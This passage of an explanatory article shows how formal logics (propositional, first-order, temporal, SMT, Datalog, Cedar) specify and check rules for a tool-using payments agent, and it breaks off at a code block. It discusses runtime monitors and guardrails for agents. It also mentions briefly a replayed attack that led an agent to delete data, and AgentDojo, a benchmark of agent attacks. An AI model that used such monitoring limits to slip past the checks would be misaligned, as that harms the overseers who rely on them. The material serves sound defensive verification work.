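# What propositional, first-order, temporal and probabilistic logics can say about how an AI agent should behave

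## What does it mean to specify an agent's behavior in logic?

Formal specification means writing rules for a system in a language whose grammar and meaning are exact enough for a computer to work with. Engineers have long written such rules for circuits, communication protocols and robots, and researchers now write them for AI agents too. A specification is a formal statement that divides an agent's possible behaviors into allowed and forbidden ones. The rule "Never transfer money while the fraud alarm is on" does this if a program can tell when a transfer happens and whether the alarm is on, whereas "Be careful with customers' money" would first need a definition of "careful".

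The logics differ in what they can express. Propositional logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds objects and the quantifiers "every" and "some". Temporal logics add "always", "eventually" and "until". The best known of these, linear temporal logic (LTL), goes back to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Probabilistic logics add bounds on how likely something is. Each addition lets an engineer write rules that the logic could not express before, but it usually makes those rules harder for a machine to reason about.

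### A payments agent and its eight rules

A company might let an agent running on a language model handle customer payments. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run outside functions. It can look up accounts, ask an employee for approval, transfer money and send email. Consumer products already come close to this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) describes assistants called dots that can detect a price drop on a television the user bought and start a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

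The company wants its agent to keep eight rules:

1. Never transfer money while the fraud alarm is on.
2. Every transfer goes to an account that some employee has verified.
3. No transfer without an earlier approval of that same transfer.
4. Every complaint is eventually answered.
5. Transfers within any hour total at most $5,000.
6. The chance of paying the wrong account is below 0.1%.
7. Two customers who differ only in nationality get the same decision.
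8. Do not harm or deceive the customer.

The eight rules differ in kind, although they look alike in English. Rule 1 concerns what is true at a single moment. Rule 3 concerns order and also requires matching a particular transfer with a particular approval. Rule 7 compares two cases that may never occur side by side. Rule 8 depends on the words "harm" and "deceive", and tool calls don't record whether either applies.

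### From behavior to trace

A formal rule must be true or false of something definite. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's observable behavior as its sequence of user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, excluding the model's internal reasoning.

To turn that sequence into logic, engineers first choose *atoms*: basic statements that are simply true or false at a given moment. Five will do for now. *Alarm* means that the fraud alarm is on, *lookup* that the agent looks up an account, *approved* that an employee grants an approval, *transfer* that money goes out, and *email* that the agent sends a message. A *valuation* assigns true or false to every atom at one moment. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of the agent's steps, with what was true at each. Here is one with four steps:

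| Step | What happens | alarm | lookup | approved | transfer | email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up a customer's account | false | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | The agent asks for approval and an employee grants it | false | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | The agent sends the customer $400 | false | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | The agent emails a receipt; the fraud alarm comes on | true | false | false | false | true |

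Logicians shorten this by listing only the true atoms at each step: {lookup} {approved} {transfer} {alarm, email}.

*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) defines a trace as a non-empty sequence of valuations, finite or infinite, and a property as a set of traces. On this view, a rule is the set of traces it allows. Five atoms give 2⁵ = 32 valuations, and so 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possible traces of four steps. Rule 1 excludes the eight valuations in which *alarm* and *transfer* are both true, which leaves 24 valuations per step and 24⁴ = 331,776 allowed traces. The trace in the table is one of them, because the alarm came on one step after the money left.

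The table's truth values leave out the $400, the customer's name and the account number. The choice of atoms determines what a rule can be about. In one recorded attack that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, the agent made four calls (a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion). Their translation kept only the approval and the deletion, because none of their rules concerned the other two. Omissions can also cause problems. The recorded runs in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of attacks on agents, contain no approval events, so a rule requiring approval before a transfer is violated by honest and dishonest transfers alike.

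Logs are always finite, but much of the theory uses infinite traces because an agent with no planned end date has no natural last step. The choice between finite and infinite traces matters for Rule 4, since a complaint still open at the end of today's log may be answered tomorrow.

### Four tasks for one rule

Written in LTL, Rule 1 is

G ¬(alarm ∧ transfer)

where G means "at every step from now on", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". People do at least four different things with such a formula.

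*Monitoring* checks the formula on one trace, often while the trace is still growing. On a finished trace of four steps, the formula unfolds into four checks, one per step, of whether *alarm* and *transfer* are both true. *VIGIL* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, relies on the same kind of unfolding. Judging a growing trace is harder, and Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, use prefixes to do it. A bad prefix is a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix is one whose every continuation satisfies it. A single transfer under alarm makes a bad prefix for Rule 1. The rule has no good prefixes, because the next step can always break it, so the most a monitor can report on the trace above is that no violation has occurred yet. A monitor can also act before a tool call is sent. *Enforcing Temporal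 Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves for its own system that if the trace complied before, it still complies after the system appends the next tool call.

*Policy analysis* examines rules before the agent runs, so it needs no trace. Its central question is satisfiability, meaning whether any trace makes a formula true. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must send each refund in the same step that an employee approves it. This rule and Rule 1 are satisfiable together, for instance by a trace in which the alarm stays off. If we add the assumption that at some step an approval arrives while the alarm is on, no trace satisfies all three. The two rules conflict only in that situation, which their author may not have considered. Implication reduces to the same question, since one rule implies another exactly when no trace satisfies the first and violates the second.

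*Model checking* tests whether every run of a given model of the system satisfies the rule. If the agent's software reads the alarm in one step and sends the money in the next, a model checker would return a counterexample such as {lookup} {alarm, transfer}, in which the alarm is off when the software reads it and comes on just before the payment. A thousand logs without a violation might never include that run. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) describes model checking as covering all behaviors of the model, while run-time verification covers only the executions that occur and gives weaker guarantees. However, the model has to be right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes building AI systems around a specification, a world model and a verifier, calls for the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. If the engineers'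 model leaves out the possibility that the alarm changes between two steps, the faulty software will pass the check.

*Synthesis* builds a controller from the rule automatically. Someone must first divide the atoms, giving *transfer* to the agent and *alarm* to the outside world, and the controller has to keep the rule whatever the outside world does. In the setup of Aminof and colleagues, the agent moves first in every step, so it must decide whether to transfer before learning whether the alarm will be on. It can then guarantee Rule 1 only by never transferring anything. If the agent reads the alarm before acting, it can also guarantee the rule by transferring only while the alarm is off. If the customer must also eventually get paid, synthesis fails under either order, because the alarm might stay on forever. Policy analysis still finds no conflict between the two requirements, since many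 traces satisfy both.

### Decidability and cost

A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Calling a question undecidable means that no such algorithm can exist for all its instances, though many single instances may be easy. Among decidable questions, theorists sort by how the cost grows with the length of the input, in the worst case:

- A question is in NP if a program can confirm every "yes" in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) once it has the right evidence, such as a valuation that makes a formula true.
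- A question is in PSPACE if a program can answer it with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, however long that takes.
- A question takes doubly exponential time if the bound on the number of steps is 2 raised to a power that is itself exponential in the input's length; 2 to the power 2¹⁰ already has 309 digits.

A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

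The four tasks are kept separate because one language can make some of them easy and others impossible. Bauer and colleagues worked this out for LTL and for a first-order version of it that they had designed for policies on Android apps. The quantifiers in the first-order version range over the objects that appear in the trace. The synthesis figure for LTL is in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (Fearnley, Peled and Schewe, 2012).

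| Task | LTL | First-order LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: judge a finished trace | time proportional to formula length times trace length | PSPACE-complete |
| Monitoring: decide whether a growing trace is already a bad prefix | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Policy analysis: satisfiability | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| Model checking | PSPACE-complete | decidable, with at most exponential memory |
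| Synthesis | complete for doubly exponential time | undecidable |

The bottom right entry follows from the satisfiability result because, when the agent controls every atom, a controller exists exactly when some trace satisfies the rule. Model checking is decidable in that column even though satisfiability is not. A model with finitely many states contains only finitely many accounts and payments, so "every account" refers to a finite list, whereas satisfiability ranges over every conceivable trace. Monitoring is still possible despite the undecidable entry for growing traces. Bauer and colleagues built a monitor whose verdicts are always correct, but it gives no verdict on some traces that are already certain to violate the rule.

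These problems are often easier in practice than their complexity classes suggest. For LTL model checking, *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) points to an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the formula but linear in the size of the model. This helps because rules tend to be short and models large. For synthesis, Fearnley and colleagues report a common defense of the high complexity, which is that temporal formulas are very compact and the complexity reflects the size of the resulting system.

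### What it means to express a rule

A language can express a rule if one of its formulas is true of every behavior the rule allows and of no others. "Never transfer money" rules out every trace that Rule 1 forbids, but it also rules out many that Rule 1 allows, so it does not express Rule 1.

Writing a formula for a rule shows that a language can express it, but failing to find one doesn't show that the language can't, because there are infinitely many formulas to try. University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory* (2025) lecture slides describe the standard method for proving that a language can't express a rule, which is to find two behaviors, one allowed and one forbidden, on which every formula of the language has the same truth value. A formula expressing the rule would have to be true of the allowed behavior and false of the forbidden one, so no such formula exists.

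A toy language makes the method concrete. Call it the checklist language: its basic formulas state that an atom was true at some step or other, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. Compare two traces:

- {alarm} {transfer}
- {alarm, transfer} { }

Rule 1 allows the upper trace and forbids the lower. In both traces, *alarm* and *transfer* were each true at some step and no other atom was ever true, so every basic formula has the same truth value on both. The truth value of a compound formula depends only on the truth values of its parts, so every compound formula also has the same truth value on both. Therefore, no formula in the checklist language can express Rule 1.

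Such a result holds only for a fixed set of atoms. If the checklist language gains a new atom, *transfer under alarm*, it can express Rule 1 directly, but the difficulty then lies in the program that sets that atom.

In richer languages, a single pair may not be enough to show that a rule can't be expressed. The University of Washington slides prove that two finite structures satisfying the same first-order sentences are identical except for the names of their elements, because a long enough sentence can describe a finite structure completely. Showing that a first-order formula can't express a rule therefore takes an infinite series of pairs, one for each depth to which a formula can nest its quantifiers. One such rule is that a log must have an even number of entries, as it would if every payment left both a debit and a credit. If formulas can refer only to the order of the entries, no formula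 of nesting depth *k* separates a log of 2ᵏ + 1 entries from one of 2ᵏ + 2, although only one of them has an even number. Every formula has some nesting depth and fails on the pair for that depth, so none can express the rule.

Expressiveness in this sense ignores length, but length can decide whether a formula is usable, because every task takes more computation as the formula gets longer. Aminof and colleagues discuss two temporal logics for finite traces, one with operators that point forward from the first step and one with operators that point backward from the last. Both can express the same rules, but translating a formula from either into the other can make it exponentially longer. When the same researchers extended the two logics to infinite traces, each could express the same rules as LTL, but synthesis takes doubly exponential time for the forward-looking version and singly exponential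 time for the backward-looking one. A team whose rules are about as short in either language therefore has good reason to use the backward-looking one. Rule 3 is already phrased that way in English, since it refers to an "earlier approval".

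## What can propositional logic say, and where does it stop?

Propositional logic is the simplest specification language, and the richer logics all contain it. It consists of atoms and a few connectives, and its formulas are true or false of one valuation at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines its formulas in two clauses: every atom is a formula, and applying a connective to formulas gives another formula. Four connectives are enough here:

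- ¬A ("not A") is true exactly when A is false.
- A ∧ B ("A and B") is true exactly when both parts are true.
- A ∨ B ("A or B") is true when at least one part is true.
- A → B ("if A, then B") is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise.

Rule 1 becomes ¬(alarm ∧ transfer), or equivalently transfer → ¬alarm. At the step {alarm, email}, *alarm* is true and *transfer* is false, so alarm ∧ transfer is false and the formula is true. The formula leaves out "never", which G expressed in the LTL version. A trace *passes* a propositional formula if the formula is true at each of its steps.

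### Every set of valuations has a formula

With *n* atoms there are 2ⁿ valuations. A rule about a single moment allows some of them and forbids the rest, so five atoms give 2³² = 4,294,967,296 different rules of this kind. Propositional logic can express all of them, by a simple recipe. For each allowed valuation, join all the atoms with "and", putting ¬ before the false ones. The valuation {approved} gives

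¬alarm ∧ ¬lookup ∧ approved ∧ ¬transfer ∧ ¬email

which is true there and nowhere else. Joining these descriptions with "or" gives a formula that is true at exactly the allowed valuations. If the rule allows none, alarm ∧ ¬alarm will do. For Rule 1 the recipe produces 24 descriptions containing 120 atom occurrences, and the result is equivalent to the formula above, which contains two.

Logicians call this property functional completeness. Because of it, a new connective such as "exactly one of" can shorten formulas but can't express any new rule. If propositional logic can't express a rule, the rule must depend on something the atoms leave out. Rule 6 depends on a probability and Rule 7 on the decision another customer received, and a valuation contains neither. Rule 8 is easy to write as ¬(harm ∨ deceive), but someone has to supply the two atoms.

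### Why the current step can't settle Rule 3

Rule 3 allows no transfer without an earlier approval of that same transfer. Compare two traces, and suppose that the approval in the upper one is for the transfer that follows:

- {approved} {transfer}
- {email} {transfer}

Rule 3 allows the upper trace and forbids the lower. Their last steps have the same valuation, so every formula has the same truth value at both. A formula that is false at {email} would reject the lower trace at its first step, but it would also reject a trace in which the agent sends one email and does nothing else, which Rule 3 allows.

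Suppose some formula expressed Rule 3. The upper trace would pass, so the formula would be true at {approved} and at {transfer}. The single email would also pass, so the formula would be true at {email}. The formula would then be true at both steps of the lower trace, so that trace would pass even though Rule 3 forbids it. Therefore, no formula over these five atoms can express Rule 3. A guardrail that inspects each tool call on its own has the same limit.

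No truth table can define the word "earlier". *Approved* is false at the last step of both traces, yet "approved earlier" is true only in the upper one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* makes the same point about "necessarily". "2 + 2 = 4" and "Someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but only the sum is necessarily true, so the truth value of "necessarily A" doesn't depend only on the truth value of A. Temporal logics add operators that can express "earlier". Rules 4 and 5 also look beyond the current step. For example, whether a $3,000 transfer breaks Rule 5 depends on what went out during the previous hour.

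### Keeping the past in an atom

Propositional logic can still distinguish the two traces if a small program running beside the agent watches for approvals and maintains one more atom, *on-file*, which is true when an unused approval has arrived at an earlier step. The traces become {approved} {transfer, on-file} and {email} {transfer}. The formula transfer → on-file holds at every step of the first trace but fails at the transfer in the second.

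This is a good reply, and people who build formal models do it all the time. Rintanen (2021), in *Planning and SAT*, defines how an action updates such atoms: an atom is true at the next step if something has just made it true, or if it was true already and nothing has made it false. Writing on-file@t for the value of *on-file* at step *t*, and ↔ for "has the same truth value as", the update law for this one is

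on-file@(t+1) ↔ approved@t ∨ (on-file@t ∧ ¬transfer@t)

The last part uses up an approval once the money has gone out, so that one approval can't cover two payments.

With a single memory atom, however, approving a $40 refund would also clear a $4,000 payment to someone else. Rule 3 requires an approval of the same transfer, so each transfer needs its own atom. A batch of 200 known invoices needs 200 memory atoms and 200 implications of the form transferᵢ → on-fileᵢ. This solves the problem if the company knows every transfer in advance.

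But the program that maintains the atoms now encodes most of the rule. If that program mistakenly sets *on-file* when the agent requests an approval instead of when an employee grants one, then transfer → on-file can be true at every step of a run that breaks Rule 3. Analyzing the formulas alone can also give wrong answers about the policy. Suppose the company stops granting approvals and adds the rule ¬approved. Under Rule 3, the agent can then never transfer anything. A program that analyzes only the two formulas will find that the valuation {transfer, on-file} satisfies both and report that transfers are still possible. To get the right answer, it also needs the update law and the fact that no approval was on file at the start, so the analysis has to cover several steps.

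Memory atoms also run out when an agent has no planned end date, because it will make transfers that nobody could list beforehand. Suppose the agent has *k* memory atoms, which can be in 2ᵏ states. If *k* + 1 transfers are waiting, employees may have approved any of 2ᵏ⁺¹ combinations of them, so at least two combinations must leave the memory in the same state. Those two combinations differ on whether some transfer was approved. When the agent makes that transfer, the valuation is the same in both cases, so any formula gives the same result in both and is wrong in one of them.

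A program with a growing database can avoid this limit by looking up the current transfer and setting a single atom, *matched*. The formula transfer → matched then works for any number of transfers. However, the database code now checks whether the amounts agree, whether the account is right and whether someone has already used the approval, and analyzing the formula won't reveal mistakes in that code.

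### Writing out Rule 2 for every object

Rule 2 states that every transfer goes to an account that some employee has verified. Propositional logic has no words for "every" and "some", but a company with complete lists can replace the rule with one copy for each named object. This is called *propositional expansion*. Let goes(17, 4032) be the atom for "transfer 17 goes to account 4032" and verified(8, 4032) the atom for "employee 8 has verified account 4032". Despite the parentheses, each is a single atom with no inner structure. For 50 employees, the copy for this transfer and this account is

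goes(17, 4032) → verified(1, 4032) ∨ verified(2, 4032) ∨ … ∨ verified(50, 4032)

With 200 transfers and 10,000 accounts, the company needs 200 × 10,000 = 2,000,000 such implications. Each contains 51 atom occurrences, so the whole formula contains 102,000,000 atom occurrences. It uses 2.5 million different atoms, of which 2 million are for pairs of a transfer and an account and 500,000 are for pairs of an employee and an account.

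Better encodings make this much smaller. The long "or" for account 4032 is the same for all 200 transfers, so an engineer can define an atom ok(4032) once and reuse it. The 10,000 definitions contain 510,000 atom occurrences and the 2 million shortened implications contain 4 million, for a total of 4.51 million. Rintanen describes another method, called factoring, for actions such as moving an object between places. For 100 objects and 50 places, one atom for every combination would take 100 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 atoms, whereas separate atoms for the object, the origin and the destination take 200. Applied to transfers, factoring would replace 2 million atoms per step with 10,200. However, if two transfers happen in the same step, the atoms no longer show which one went to which account.

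Every encoding depends on the lists. A new employee changes all 10,000 definitions, and a new account adds another definition and 200 implications, although the rule in English stays the same. No single formula expresses Rule 2 for every possible list of accounts. A formula mentions only finitely many atoms, so there can always be a transfer to an account that it doesn't mention, and its truth value is the same whether or not an employee has verified that account. First-order logic adds quantifiers, which let an engineer state the rule once for all lists.

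### Writing out time

Expansion also works for time if the number of steps is fixed, with one copy of each atom per step. Engineers have used this method for decades in planning and model checking.

AI planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Rintanen traces the propositional approach to a 1992 paper by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman. A planner builds one formula that joins a description of the start, a copy of the update laws for each pair of neighboring steps, and the goal at step *t*. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of *t* actions reaches the goal, and a satisfying valuation shows which states the plan passes through. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the planner tries another length. Kautz, in *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, recalls that the idea began as a way to generate interesting test problems.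 It became competitive in 1996. Within a few years many researchers had dismissed that success as a fluke, but the approach then started winning again.

*Bounded model checking* uses nearly the same formula, with a violation of the rule in place of the goal. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced it as an alternative to binary decision diagrams, a data structure that often grew too large for the computers of the time. Take the faulty payment software from the previous section, which reads the alarm in one step and sends the money in the next. Two formulas describe it. At the start there is no transfer, so ¬transfer@0. After that, transfer@(t+1) → ¬alarm@t, because the software transfers only if the alarm was off one step earlier. The checker looks for a violation of Rule 1 at step 0 and then at step 1:

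- **Step 0:** ¬transfer@0 ∧ alarm@0 ∧ transfer@0. No valuation satisfies this.
- **Step 1:** ¬transfer@0 ∧ (transfer@1 → ¬alarm@0) ∧ alarm@1 ∧ transfer@1. Making alarm@0 false satisfies this.

The satisfying valuation describes the same counterexample as in the previous section. Because the checker started from a bound of zero, no shorter counterexample exists. The solver can also reuse what it learned at small bounds when it moves on to larger ones, as *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) explains.

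Rule 4 looks harder to check, because only an infinite run can show that a complaint never gets an answer. Biere and colleagues handled such rules by looking for loops. If the last state of a finite run can lead back to an earlier state, the system can repeat those states forever, so the finite run represents an infinite one. Their example is a three-bit register that should eventually contain only zeros, but a design error feeds in a 1 at every shift. Once the register contains 111, it stays that way, and a formula covering three states is enough to find this loop. A loop in which a complaint stays open would likewise show that the system can violate Rule 4.

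Even if the formula for *k* steps has no solution, a violation may still occur at step *k* + 1. *Synthesizing Update Schedules with Game-Based Extension of Bounded Model Checking* (2026) calls the basic method inherently incomplete for this reason. Checking enough steps to be certain can take a very long time. In *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006) give the example of a binary counter, which with 30 bits runs through 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 values before it repeats. They added a termination check that lets the method prove a rule outright, but in their experiments decision diagrams still tended to do better at proving complex rules. Planning has a similar limit. It is PSPACE-complete when the length of the plan is unbounded, although Rintanen observes that most classes of planning problems have plans of polynomial length.

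### What the simplicity buys

Satisfiability of propositional formulas, or SAT, is decidable because a formula has finitely many atoms and a program can try every valuation. This is impractical for large formulas, since 300 atoms give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ valuations. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

In practice, solvers do far better than this suggests. Most use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver sets one atom to true or false and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new formula that rules out the combination of values responsible, undoes some of its choices and continues. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) reports that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of atoms, which is the size of the Rule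 2 expansion.

The annual SAT Competition tests solvers on difficult formulas. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists 400 formulas in the main track. The winner solved 327 of them, or about 82%, within 5,000 seconds each. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that the 2026 main-track winner solved 276 within the same limit, and that the best solver running on 32 cores solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each. The organizers change the formulas every year, so the drop from 327 to 276 doesn't mean solvers got worse.

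Users don't have to trust the solver, because they can check its answers. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires 2026 main-track solvers to supply a certificate for either answer. For "satisfiable" this is a valuation, which a simple program can plug into the formula. For "unsatisfiable" it is a proof, which a small, formally verified checker can go through line by line. Green and colleagues relied on such checks when they had a coding agent write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas, at an average of $37 each. Even including checking time, these solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four recent competition winners on each family. A solver that combined more than a hundred early versions of these solvers won the 2026 track for satisfiable formulas.

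The size of a formula is a poor guide to how long a solver will take on it. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) wrote out 766 hardware models for 1 to 100 steps each and timed a solver on the resulting formulas. The time grew linearly with formula size for 333 models, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, and 17 fitted no category. No obvious difference in the form of the formulas predicted the group. The best explanation the researchers found is that, in the linear group, the solver usually built up a short summary of what the earlier steps implied for the later ones, and the summary stayed short as they added steps. In the exponential group, the summaries they could compute grew exponentially. When they shuffled the order of the clauses and literals in formulas from the linear group, which leaves the logical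 problem essentially unchanged, the solver took more than eight times as long on average. An engineer who wants to check a payments agent over 100 steps may therefore have to run the solver to find out whether the check is feasible.

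## What do objects and quantifiers add, and what do they cost?

First-order logic gives atoms such as goes(17, 4032) an inner structure. Here *goes* is a *predicate*, a statement with open places, and each place can hold a name such as 17 or a *variable* such as *t*, which can stand for any object. A *database* here means a collection of objects with one table per predicate, listing the combinations for which the predicate is true. Two quantifiers control the variables: ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "for some". Rule 2 becomes

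∀t ∀a (goes(t, a) → ∃e verified(e, a))

This line means that whenever a transfer *t* goes to an account *a*, some employee *e* has verified *a*. It has two atom occurrences and works for any company, whereas the expansion needed 102 million for one particular company.

The order of the quantifiers matters. The formula ∃e ∀t ∀a (goes(t, a) → verified(e, a)) requires one employee who has verified every account that receives money. If two accounts receive money, and Ana has verified only the first and Ben only the second, Rule 2 holds but this formula is false. The English sentence "Some employee has verified every account" can have either meaning.

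### Checking one database is cheap

A program can check Rule 2 with nested loops over transfers, accounts and employees. With 200 transfers, 10,000 accounts and 50 employees, that takes at most 100 million lookups. If the *goes* table has 200 rows, the program can instead search the 50 employees for a verifier once per row, which takes at most 10,000 lookups.

In general, checking a formula with *k* variables against a database of *n* objects takes roughly nᵏ lookups. This is polynomial time if the formula is fixed, but if the formula is part of the input, *k* can grow and the problem is PSPACE-complete. Monitoring usually falls under the polynomial-time case, because rules tend to be short.

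### No algorithm can reason about every database

Policy analysis has to cover every database the company might have. A formula is *valid* if it is true in all of them, and rule A implies rule B exactly when A → B is valid. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm decides validity for all first-order formulas.

The proof turns a question about computer programs into a question about formulas. A Turing machine is a simple program that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever stops. To describe a machine in logic, let the objects of the database be numbered, and use them both as moments in time and as cells of the tape. One formula, call it *Run*, joins four requirements:

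- The objects form an order with a first object, and every object has a next one.
- At the first moment, the machine is in its starting state at the first cell and the tape is blank.
- At each moment the machine follows its instructions.
- Every cell that the machine isn't writing on keeps its symbol.

Each instruction becomes one implication. "In state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5" becomes

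∀t ∀u ∀c ∀d (next(t, u) ∧ next(c, d) ∧ state3(t) ∧ at(t, c) ∧ one(t, c) → state5(u) ∧ at(u, d) ∧ ¬one(u, c))

The formula Run → ∃t stopped(t) is valid exactly when the machine stops. If the machine stops after 500 steps, any database that satisfies *Run* must contain those 500 steps, including the moment it stops. If the machine never stops, its endless run is itself a database in which *Run* is true and *stopped* is always false. An algorithm for validity would therefore determine which machines stop, and no algorithm can do that.

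That argument uses an infinite database, which no company has, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that the problem is also undecidable for finite databases. If we change *Run* to require that the order has a last object and that the machine has stopped by then, the new formula is true in some finite database exactly when the machine stops. So no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a finite model.

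When databases are finite but have no known size limit, a program can still try every database with one object, then every database with two, and so on. If two rules leave a loophole, this search will eventually find it. If there is no loophole, the search may never end, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem means that no method can confirm the absence of a loophole in every case. A company can avoid this problem by setting a maximum number of objects, which lets it use propositional expansion.

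### Fragments that stay decidable

Logicians have found many restricted forms of first-order logic in which satisfiability is decidable. Three rules show how four of the best known differ:

- **Freezing:** every flagged account is frozen, or ∀a (flagged(a) → frozen(a)).
- **Rule 2:** ∀t ∀a (goes(t, a) → ∃e verified(e, a)).
- **Separation of duties:** whoever requests a transfer has not verified the account it goes to, or ∀e ∀t ∀a (requested(e, t) ∧ goes(t, a) → ¬verified(e, a)).

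| Fragment | Freezing | Rule 2 | Separation of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-place predicates only | inside | outside | outside |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class | inside | outside | inside |
| Two variables | inside | inside | outside |
| Guarded fragment | inside | inside | outside |

*One-place predicates* describe objects separately and can't relate them. With only *flagged* and *frozen*, there are four kinds of account. A formula without an equality sign can't distinguish two accounts of the same kind, so an algorithm only has to check databases with at most four objects. With *k* predicates, the limit is 2ᵏ.

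Formulas in the *Bernays–Schönfinkel–Ramsey class* put every "for some" before every "for every" and have no function symbols. If such a formula is true in some database, we can delete every object except those it names and those its "for some" quantifiers pick out, because the "for every" part stays true with fewer objects. This limits the number of objects needed, so a SAT solver can check whether any database within that limit makes the formula true. Rule 2 is outside the class because deleting an employee may leave an account without a verifier, but its negation is inside: ∃t ∃a ∀e (goes(t, a) ∧ ¬verified(e, a)). An engineer can therefore decide whether a set of rules from this class implies Rule 2 by checking whether the rules and this negation can be true together.

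A formula in the *two-variable fragment* has only two variables but can reuse them. In Rule 2, the transfer is no longer needed once the account is identified, so *t* can be reused for the employee: ∀t ∀a (goes(t, a) → ∃t verified(t, a)). Separation of duties must refer to all three objects at once, so two variables are not enough. Suppose Ana and Ben each request one transfer, to different accounts. The rule allows a database in which each has verified the account for the other's transfer, but forbids one in which each has verified the account for their own. Every two-variable formula has the same truth value on both databases, because any pair of objects in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

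In the *guarded fragment*, each quantifier needs a guard, a predicate that contains all the variables in use at that point. In Rule 2, the guards are goes(t, a) and verified(e, a). Separation of duties has no single predicate containing *e*, *t* and *a*. If the log instead recorded the employee, transfer and account of each request together as request(e, t, a), the rule would become ∀e ∀t ∀a (request(e, t, a) → ¬verified(e, a)), which is guarded. The design of a log can therefore affect which rules are decidable. Satisfiability in the guarded fragment is decidable, but it is complete for doubly exponential time.

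A policy containing both Rule 2 and separation of duties, as written above, is in none of the four fragments. Treating employees, transfers and accounts as separate types makes it decidable again. Rule 2 may require another employee for a given transfer and account, but neither rule requires another transfer or account for a given employee, so the number of objects an algorithm has to consider is limited. If the company also required every employee to request some transfer, there would be no such limit, because each new employee could require a new transfer, which could require another new employee, and so on.

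### What an SMT solver adds

Policies also compare amounts, dates and text. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for reasoning about such values. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a faulty refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The SAT solver treats these as two unrelated atoms, so it can make both true. The procedure for text then rejects that valuation, because one value can't equal two different strings, and adds ¬(gold ∧ platinum). No valuation then satisfies the policy, so it can never allow a refund.

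Whether a solver can always reach an answer depends on the theory. The theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison is decidable, but it becomes undecidable if variables can be multiplied together. Many SMT solvers also accept quantifiers, but they then sometimes return "unknown". Arithmetic helps with part of Rule 5, since a solver can check x + y + z ≤ 5,000 for three transfers in the same hour, but first-order logic has no formula for the sum of an arbitrary number of transfers.

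### Chains of any length

Suppose the company also requires that no chain of shares lead from a confidential file to an outsider. Let share(x, y) mean that a share leads directly from *x* to *y*. The formula ∃x (share(file, x) ∧ share(x, outsider)) expresses a chain of two shares, and longer formulas can express chains of three or twenty, but no single first-order formula covers chains of every length.

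To see why, suppose some formula reach(x, y) did express "a chain leads from *x* to *y*". Then ∀x ∀y reach(x, y) would be true when everyone stands in one ring and shares with the next person, and false when the same people form two separate rings. Let *k* be the nesting depth of this formula's quantifiers. Compare one ring of 2ᵏ⁺² people with two rings of 2ᵏ⁺¹ each; for *k* = 3, these are one ring of 32 and two of 16. A formula of depth *k* can only describe chains of up to about 2ᵏ shares, and over that distance both databases look like a line of people. The formula therefore has the same truth value on both, which contradicts the assumption.

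*Datalog*, a rule language for databases, solves this with recursion. Two rules are enough:

- reach(x, y) if share(x, y)
- reach(x, z) if reach(x, y) and share(y, z)

A program applies the rules until they produce nothing new. If Ana receives a file and shares with Ben, who shares with an outsider, the first round produces the three direct links. The second adds (file, Ben) and (Ana, outsider), and the third adds (file, outsider), which shows that the file can leak. The process always ends because *n* objects have at most *n*² pairs.

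Recursion makes it harder to compare policies. In 1987, Oded Shmueli proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of Datalog programs, whether the two always give the same answers. This matters for access control because Rego, a popular language for writing access policies, is based on Datalog.

### Cedar stops short on purpose

Cedar is the language in which AWS customers write policies for their agents' tool calls. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that they designed it so that a program could analyze every policy exactly. A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds details such as the amount. Here is a policy for the payments agent:

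```
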